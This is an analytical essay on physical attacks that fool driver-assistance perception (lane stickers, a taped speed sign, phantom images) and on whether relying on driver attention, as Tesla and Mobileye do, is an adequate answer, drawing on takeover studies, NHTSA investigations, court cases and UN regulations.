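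The perfect score probably overstates what a production car could do. Under the simulation's formula, a car at 50 mph brakes at 90% of full force once a collision is 5.9 seconds away. At a closing speed of 20 mph, that is a gap of 52 metres. A real car that braked this early would often brake needlessly behind slower traffic, so carmakers wait until a collision is much more likely.

Sato and colleagues saw the effect of such caution in a 2019 Toyota Camry. OpenPilot steered the car, while Toyota's own system provided automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and fed a recorded attack into OpenPilot's lane detection while the car was travelling at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

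Automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was about 6 metres away. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same corrupted lane detection. Adaptive cruise control did not respond because it detected no vehicle ahead.

According to the Camry's manual, AEB activates only when a collision is extremely likely. Here the boxes were beside the lane until the car swerved, so the system had little time to react. Cardboard also reflects radar much more weakly than a car does, which may have made the boxes harder to detect. The test shows that AEB can fail when a car swerves suddenly, but ten runs with one car model and one kind of obstacle can't show how often.

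Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works only when there is something ahead to brake for. In the simulated steering attacks, it prevented about 40% of accidents because the car was accelerating towards another vehicle and AEB stopped it before it left the lane. If the car steered off an empty road into a ditch, AEB would have no vehicle to detect. It also does not respond to a wrong speed limit or a missed stop sign until a collision is close.

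An attacker can trigger hard automatic emergency braking (AEB) by making the car detect a phantom, such as a person who isn't there, unless the car requires confirmation from an independent sensor before it brakes.

### Takeovers without a warning

Research on real drivers has mostly examined cars that alert the driver to take over. In a simulator experiment reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) used three beeps and a text message to tell drivers, seven seconds before a collision, that there was a problem and they had to act.

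*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such prompted takeovers. It cites an earlier analysis in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the request to their first deliberate steering or braking, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another data set, of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was about 1.14 seconds. The review reports that takeover times usually have a long tail, so a substantial minority of drivers need far longer than the average.

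A perception attack does not trigger a request for the driver to take over, so the driver has to notice the problem first. Studies in which drivers are prompted to take over largely omit this step. Experiments on silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without warning, are closer to the conditions of an attack.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues had drivers supervise an automated car on a simulated bend. During each 15-second trial, the car began to steer slightly too much or too little and drifted towards the edge of the road. The researchers note that a real car might do this if it followed the wrong road marking, which is the error a false-lane attack is meant to cause.

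Mole and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies in which drivers responded to silent steering failures in about one to two seconds when the need was urgent and obvious. They found that drivers responded more slowly when the drift was gentler. Drivers can therefore use up much of the extra time that a mild error seems to give them, which matters for a false speed limit. Response times also varied with mental workload. A model built from these results, including the differences between drivers, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

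*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) tested subtler failures at 70 mph on a simulated motorway. The automation switched itself off with a steering change of only 0.2 degrees while drivers had their hands off the wheel. Thirty drivers each experienced 12 failures and eventually noticed every one. But when they also had to find arrows on a touchscreen, they took longer and left their lane more often.

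Like McAfee's tester, the drivers in these experiments had reason to expect trouble. Mole and colleagues' participants knew their task was to keep the car on the road, and an error occurred in every trial. Louw and colleagues told their participants that the automation would fail without warning.

The official 2.5-second figure may be too high for an obvious steering error. But even these alert drivers needed one to two seconds, and the road patch moved a car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, so they would still have responded too late to keep the car in its lane.

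### Mistakes that drivers do catch

Drivers often correct assistance systems. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, a team that tested five Level 2 cars in naturalistic driving encountered an adverse event about once every 8 miles, usually a lane-keeping problem. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with such a system would encounter about 1,250 events. If drivers missed even a small share of the dangerous ones, crashes would be far more common than they are.

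*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence about speed limits. Seventeen Porsche employees each commuted for a week in a car that chose its speed from map data and camera readings of signs. After each intervention, they recorded the reason.

The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, about once every 1.7 minutes. In 179 cases, roughly one every 24 kilometres, they corrected a misread sign or wrong map information. In another 207 they corrected a mistake about the vehicle ahead, and in nearly half of these the system had not detected that vehicle. Altered-sign and hiding attacks cause similar errors, but these occurred without an attack, and the drivers caught them without a warning.

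The conditions favoured the drivers, however. They knew both the system and the road, so they could recognise a wrong speed limit from memory. They also steered themselves, which kept them more involved than Level 2 drivers need to be. The study recorded no errors that drivers overlooked.

Some drivers may also not want to correct a limit that is too high. On straight roads, drivers' most common adjustment was to set the speed slightly above the legal limit. A driver who normally does that may accept a false limit 10 mph too high, though probably not one 50 mph too high.

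*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds of the recordings involve carmakers' own assistance systems, and the rest involve OpenPilot.

Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, 65.6% started before the assistance switched off. This shows that many drivers were acting on their own judgement, but not that they acted early. The median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off.

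The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by drivers. In 97 of them, a vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or was recorded in a way that didn't match the video. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, but a successful hiding attack could produce the same mismatch.

The danger often continued after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before, as measured by time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Half of the closing cases took more than about 2.1 seconds to resolve.

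When an attack causes a perception error, a supervising driver needs time to notice the error and more time to correct it. A driver who brakes one second before an impact has reacted but may still hit the vehicle ahead. Reaction time alone therefore understates how long human correction takes.

The data set contains only takeovers, so it omits cases where the driver never noticed that the system had missed a vehicle, whether the car recovered by itself or crashed. The recordings show that drivers often catch silent errors, but not what share they miss.

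### Attention and driver monitoring

Drivers' habits change once they trust a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied drivers using Pilot Assist, Volvo's lane-centring system. Once they were used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). People rarely take both hands off the wheel when driving manually, so this doesn't mean that they did so for most of the journey.

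Research published by the VDA, the German car industry's association, found that drivers of hands-free Level 2 systems watched the road as much as or more than drivers of systems that required hands on the wheel, and that their interventions took no longer when the system reached its limits. According to the report, monitoring the driver's gaze makes up for the physical disadvantage of having hands off the wheel. The association represents carmakers, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the finding is a fair objection to treating hands on the wheel as the measure of readiness.

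Many cars have monitored drivers by checking for hands on the steering wheel. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) tested three 2018 Teslas that did this by sensing force on the wheel. The cars were supposed to prompt the driver to put a hand on the wheel about every 25 seconds during highway driving. The study also tested how the cars alerted a distracted driver to shifted lanes, a lane departure and an S-shaped curve.

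The results varied greatly, even when the same car repeated the same kind of test. The cars did best on extreme curves while the driver ignored requests to take over, and worst on seemingly simpler tasks such as detecting a lane departure. The researchers attribute some of the late alerts to the cars' computer vision. An attack that corrupts the car's view of the road could therefore also delay alerts that depend on that view. The tests covered three cars with early 2020 software, so they are weak evidence about later versions.

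Reminders every 25 seconds are too infrequent to bring back a driver's attention during an attack. At 65 mph the car covers more than 700 metres between reminders. A force sensor also can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one reading a phone with a hand on the wheel.

A camera aimed at the driver's eyes can detect when the driver looks away from the road and issue an alert within seconds. The benefit would depend on the attack. Suppose 10% of drivers are looking away when a false speed limit takes effect, and gaze alerts cut this to 2%. Four-fifths of the drivers who would have been looking away would now have a chance to notice the acceleration. The same alerts would help far less against a road patch that moves the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, because most drivers would react too late even if they were already watching the road.

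## When "the driver must pay attention" is a legitimate answer

Tesla and Mobileye have responded to false lanes, false speed limits and phantoms in much the same way, saying that the system supports a human driver, who must stay alert. These attacks give the driver between several seconds and no time to react. Whether this is a good reply depends on the attack and on what the company means by it.

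### Three claims in one sentence

"The driver must pay attention" can mean three different things:

- **Design:** the company built the product for use with a supervising driver.
- **Risk:** because a driver supervises, the attack is unlikely to hurt anyone.
- **Responsibility:** if the attack does hurt someone, the driver is at fault.

In its subscription agreement for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla states that the product requires active supervision, with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and that customers are "always responsible" for safe operation and for any speeding. The clause does not include an estimate of how well drivers supervise. Tesla did make a claim about risk in its 2019 reply to Keen, where it called the stickers "not a realistic concern".

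A description of the design can be true while the claim about risk is false. The number of errors that nobody corrects is roughly:

uncorrected errors = cars passing × share fooled × share of drivers who miss the error

Suppose 10,000 Level 2 cars pass an altered sign, half of them misread it, and 2% of the drivers in those cars miss the error. That leaves 100 uncorrected errors, even though every driver had a duty to watch.

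Real crashes show the same gap between duty and performance. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too thin. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

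| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Most of the drivers had more time to react than they would have with a false lane, and they had passed Tesla's checks on driver engagement.

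These figures come only from crashes, so they can't show what share of errors drivers catch. NHTSA also treated the crashes as ordinary failures, not attacks. But the figures do show that drivers using a correctly labelled Level 2 system can fail to react to a danger in plain view for ten seconds.

### What carmakers can fairly say

The SAE standard defines Level 2 by the driver's supervision, so a carmaker that points to the driver is relying on a duty that was set in advance. Drivers accept that duty when they switch the system on, and subscribers to Full Self-Driving accept it in writing. NHTSA took a similar view when it closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017. It noted that the system needs the driver's continual and full attention, and it found no trend that pointed to a safety defect.

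No car can be made safe against every change someone might make to a road. A person who moves a barrier at night can make a careful human driver crash, and few people would blame the carmaker. If carmakers were held responsible for every altered sign, they might set their software to reject signs so readily that it ignored real ones.

Telling drivers to pay attention can reduce the risk. A company that promised its cars could cope with forged signs would give drivers a reason to stop checking. The warning is therefore worth giving to customers even when it is a poor answer to a researcher.

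### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a danger of relying on human oversight. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

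Elish's argument fits a driver whose car steers towards oncoming traffic because of a few stickers. It fits much less well when a driver on cruise control watches the speed climb from 35 to 60 mph and does nothing. It doesn't remove the driver's responsibility, but it does mean that anyone assigning blame should first establish how much control the driver had.

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. These include sensor limits and misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver reading a message because the car has driven well for an hour. If designers can predict that drivers will ignore a warning in the manual, the warning has not removed the hazard.

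A carmaker that has to plan for inattentive drivers in ordinary traffic can't reasonably assume attentive ones when it assesses an attack, because a driver is equally inattentive whether tape or worn paint has misled the camera. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a carmaker could argue that it doesn't cover altered signs, but the same reasoning about drivers would still apply.

### Five conditions

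The driver is a good answer to a disclosed attack if:

1. The driver can perceive the error, either on the road or in what the car does.
2. Enough time then remains for an ordinary driver to act.
3. The car monitors the driver well enough to make attention likely.
4. The company's marketing has not led the driver to expect more than the system can do.
5. The company is not avoiding a reasonable repair.

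Whether the driver can notice the error and has time to correct it depends on the attack, so a company has to assess both for each report. Driver monitoring and marketing apply to the whole product, and if either is bad, it weakens the company's reply to every attack. The repair condition is needed because even a good driver misses some errors. The driver's duty to pay attention doesn't justify leaving in place an error the company could cheaply prevent.

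Whether a repair is reasonable depends partly on its side effects. A filter is not a reasonable repair if it makes the car miss real stop signs or needs a computer that won't fit in older cars. Refusing to add a check against a speed limit the car already stores is harder to justify.

The more of the driving a system takes over, the more monitoring it needs to keep the driver's attention. Nobody calls ordinary cruise control unsafe for failing the monitoring condition, but it leaves the steering to the driver, who can't look away for long without drifting out of the lane.

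An attack that fails these conditions may not be dangerous. For example, it may work only in a laboratory or slow the car only slightly. In that case, the company should explain this, which is a better answer than saying the driver must pay attention.

### Stickers, tape and phantoms

The table applies the conditions to the three attacks on Teslas, as things stood when the researchers published them.

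| Condition | Keen's stickers | McAfee's taped sign | Phantom on a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver can perceive the error | Yes, when the car steers | Yes, from the speed | Only once the car brakes |
| Time to act | Little if traffic is coming | Several seconds | None before the braking |
| Monitoring | Too weak | Less important, as the driver steers | Too weak |
| Marketing | Misleading name | Ordinary cruise control, in a car sold with Autopilot | Misleading name |
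| No reasonable repair avoided | Doubtful | Partly met | Doubtful |
| Is the driver a good answer? | Only on an empty road | Mostly | No |

The entries on monitoring and the name are based on NHTSA's later findings. Investigators found drivers reacting late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware. They also thought the word "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers mostly use words such as "assist" or "team".

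"The driver must pay attention" is most convincing as an answer to the taped sign, because the driver can feel the car accelerate, has time to brake and is already steering. The answer's main weakness is that, as Mobileye itself argued, the altered sign could fool people too. Neither company announced a fix for older cars, though Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle the altered sign. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told CBS News that the study showed the danger of relying too heavily on such technology, and he called the name Autopilot misleading. His criticism applies more to automatic steering than to cruise control.

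For the Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, the reply is close to complete.

With the stickers, the outcome depends on traffic, which the driver doesn't control. An attentive driver might easily correct the car on an empty road but hit a lorry on a busy one. Tesla also did not address Keen's proposed fix in its reply.

Telling the driver to pay attention works least well against phantoms. "The driver won't even notice at all," Yisroel Mirsky said in an article reposted by Cyber@BGU. His team had looked for the parts of an advertisement where a viewer was least likely to see the false sign.

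Tesla might do better to argue here that needless braking rarely hurts anyone. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended that investigation in July because it found little danger to drivers and a large fall in incidents. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the case, but received only 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It also found that the braking did not shorten the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision.

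Those errors were accidental, whereas an attacker could choose a faster road or a moment when a lorry is close behind. Still, the findings are better evidence of low risk than a statement about attentive drivers. Tesla had also released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, so it did not rely on the driver's attention instead of fixing the problem.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Regulators and courts have tested the answer "the driver must pay attention" mostly in cases where nobody had tampered with the road. The most important case is recall 23V838, which Tesla filed in December 2023 after two months of meetings with NHTSA. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

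In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA investigators concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a permissive system, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency found a defect in the product even though drivers had a duty to pay attention.

The investigation also raises doubts about Tesla's assurance that a driver can easily override Autopilot. The car resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, and if they persisted, automatic steering switched off. Competing systems paused and then resumed by themselves. In 55 crashes, drivers had apparently switched off automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those, the crash happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

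Tesla's remedy enlarged the warnings, increased monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter rules near traffic signals and signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. An optional setting turned off cruise control and steering together, so that a driver would notice the change.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was good enough, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency tested the update with the cabin camera covered and found no change in when the warnings began. Drivers could also reverse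 the optional setting, even while driving. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

The complaints are now about Full Self-Driving. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked for federal action, citing an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) also describes two open NHTSA investigations. In one, which covers 3.2 million cars, the agency is examining whether the system fails to detect problems, or to warn drivers, in poor visibility. The other covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The videos make it foreseeable that some drivers will fall asleep, though they can't show how common this is.

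### Crash investigators and juries

The NTSB, which investigates crashes but can only recommend changes, has repeatedly divided the blame between the driver and the system. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a highway barrier, and the driver did not react. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to a driver who was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Autopilot's error was much like the one Keen produced with stickers, although nobody had tampered with this road.

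Before Tesla replied to Keen, the NTSB had partly blamed a lack of system controls for a fatal Tesla crash. CyberScoop's article on the stickers mentioned that finding and reported that California police had arrested a Tesla driver for allegedly falling asleep drunk at the wheel.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered who was responsible for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, according to Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

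Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving it owing $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

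McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have controlled the car but looked for a phone at 62 mph instead. The jury gave him most of the blame, but not all. If that approach survives, a carmaker can't clear itself of blame just by proving that the driver was careless.

The verdict against Tesla may not survive. Tesla has appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This is a serious objection to the condition about repair, because a jury can always imagine one more safeguard. The objection is weaker in Tesla's case because NHTSA found the company an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems, although the agency made that comparison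 years after McGee's car left the factory.

Other cases have ended without a verdict. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in September Tesla settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the driver. The judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading.

### Marketing rules and UN regulations

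California's DMV brought a case against Tesla over its marketing. An administrative judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as Electrek (2026) reported. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of the name (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla stopped using it in its California marketing, and had already added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving. The department announced in February 2026 that Tesla would avoid suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

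New wording can't change what owners already believe, and what they believed is hard to prove. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes Tesla's argument, in a separate lawsuit by buyers, that nothing shows they all saw the disputed statement. That argument matters for compensation, but road safety suffers even if only some drivers expected too much.

Two United Nations regulations set rules in advance for the countries that apply them, including the EU's members but not the United States. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. It requires carmakers to monitor whether drivers are engaged, to warn them with increasing urgency and to avoid misleading descriptions of the system. The conditions on monitoring and marketing are thus, in effect, requirements for approval.

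Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, comes closest to covering perception attacks. It requires carmakers to assess the threats to each type of vehicle and keep watching for new ones. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, so a carmaker could argue that a sticker on a public road doesn't count.

| Measure | Main subject | Deliberate attacks? | Position in late 2026 |
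|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 23V838 | Driver engagement | No | Nearly all cars updated, no announced result on whether it worked |
| NTSB findings | Causes of crashes | No | Recommendations only |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Fault for a death | No | On appeal |
| California DMV case | Marketing | No | Tesla complied |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver engagement and misuse | No | In force outside the US |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | Yes, but unclear for altered roads | In force outside the US |

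No authority in the table has ruled on whether an attentive driver is an adequate defense against a forged sign. The rulings on ordinary failures are still relevant because they involve the same drivers and the same monitoring.

### What bug bounties leave out

Tesla ruled out a bug bounty for Keen, whose stickers had put a car in the wrong lane, but praised the "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" behind the report, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. A month earlier, two researchers had won $35,000 at a hacking contest for using a flaw in a Tesla's web browser to break into the car's software.

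The difference is sensible because companies pay bounties for flaws that engineers can find in the code and fix. Researchers could submit thousands of slightly different stickers that all exploit one weakness in lane detection, and a company that paid for each would be buying the same information repeatedly.

But a report that is excluded from payment can easily be left out of the rest of the process too. A report about an altered road may get only a polite email, without the severity rating and repair date that a software flaw usually gets. Tesla's 2020 answer on phantoms reached the public because the researchers passed it on, as neither Tesla nor Mobileye replied to WIRED.

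A company could refuse to pay for a report and still handle it properly. It could name the affected software versions, test how quickly ordinary drivers notice the error, and explain which repairs it considered and why it rejected any of them. Outsiders could then judge whether relying on the driver's attention is an adequate safeguard. Without that information, researchers have little except publicity to press for a repair.

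### When the company removes the driver

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* classes the company's robotaxis as Level 4, so the design can no longer rely on a driver, and there is no driver to blame. Tesla can still claim that the risk from an attack is low, but it needs a reason other than driver supervision.

The cars have changed much less. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla planned to launch in Austin with slightly modified versions of the Model Y it sells to customers, using a system that relies on cameras and needs no detailed local maps. The Cybercab, which joined the service in September 2026, also drives using cameras. An attack that fools a customer's Tesla could therefore fool a robotaxi too, but it might fail because the software may differ and has changed a great deal since the published attacks. Tesla does not appear to have published tests that would show whether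 these attacks work on its robotaxis.

A Cybercab has no driver, but its passenger has a stop button. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), pressing it makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects the passenger to support staff. The button might help if an attack makes the car read a false speed limit and the passenger happens to be watching, but it would be useless if the car detects a false lane. Passengers have no duty to watch the road, and some trips have no passenger. Tesla's remote staff also can't take over a car at driving speed.

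Speeding shows how responsibility shifts when a car has no driver. Under the subscription agreement, a customer who uses Full Self-Driving is responsible for any speeding, but a robotaxi passenger cannot be. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes a petition for NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless cars for speeding in school zones. The evidence is thin, with three videos and four incidents, no crashes and no sign of an attack. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If a forged sign did make a robotaxi speed past a school, Tesla would have no driver to hold responsible.

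The driverless fleet is still small. NHTSA put the number of cars covered by the petition at about 1,000, and Lambert suspects that many of them are not in active service. There are far more supervised Teslas, so "the driver must pay attention" still applies to most Teslas that drive themselves, with or without supervision. It also applies to the Bay Area robotaxis, which still have supervising drivers. Tesla could therefore need to answer the same disclosed attack differently in different cities.

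If a company dismisses a report because a driver can override the car, as Tesla did with the stickers, it should record that reason and reopen the report before it operates cars without a driver.

Kothari reports that Tesla is inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for private use, with a $299 monthly subscription for the self-driving software. Tesla's contract for supervised cars makes the owner responsible for speeding. If the Cybercab contract did the same, owners would be responsible for the speed of a car with no steering wheel or pedals.
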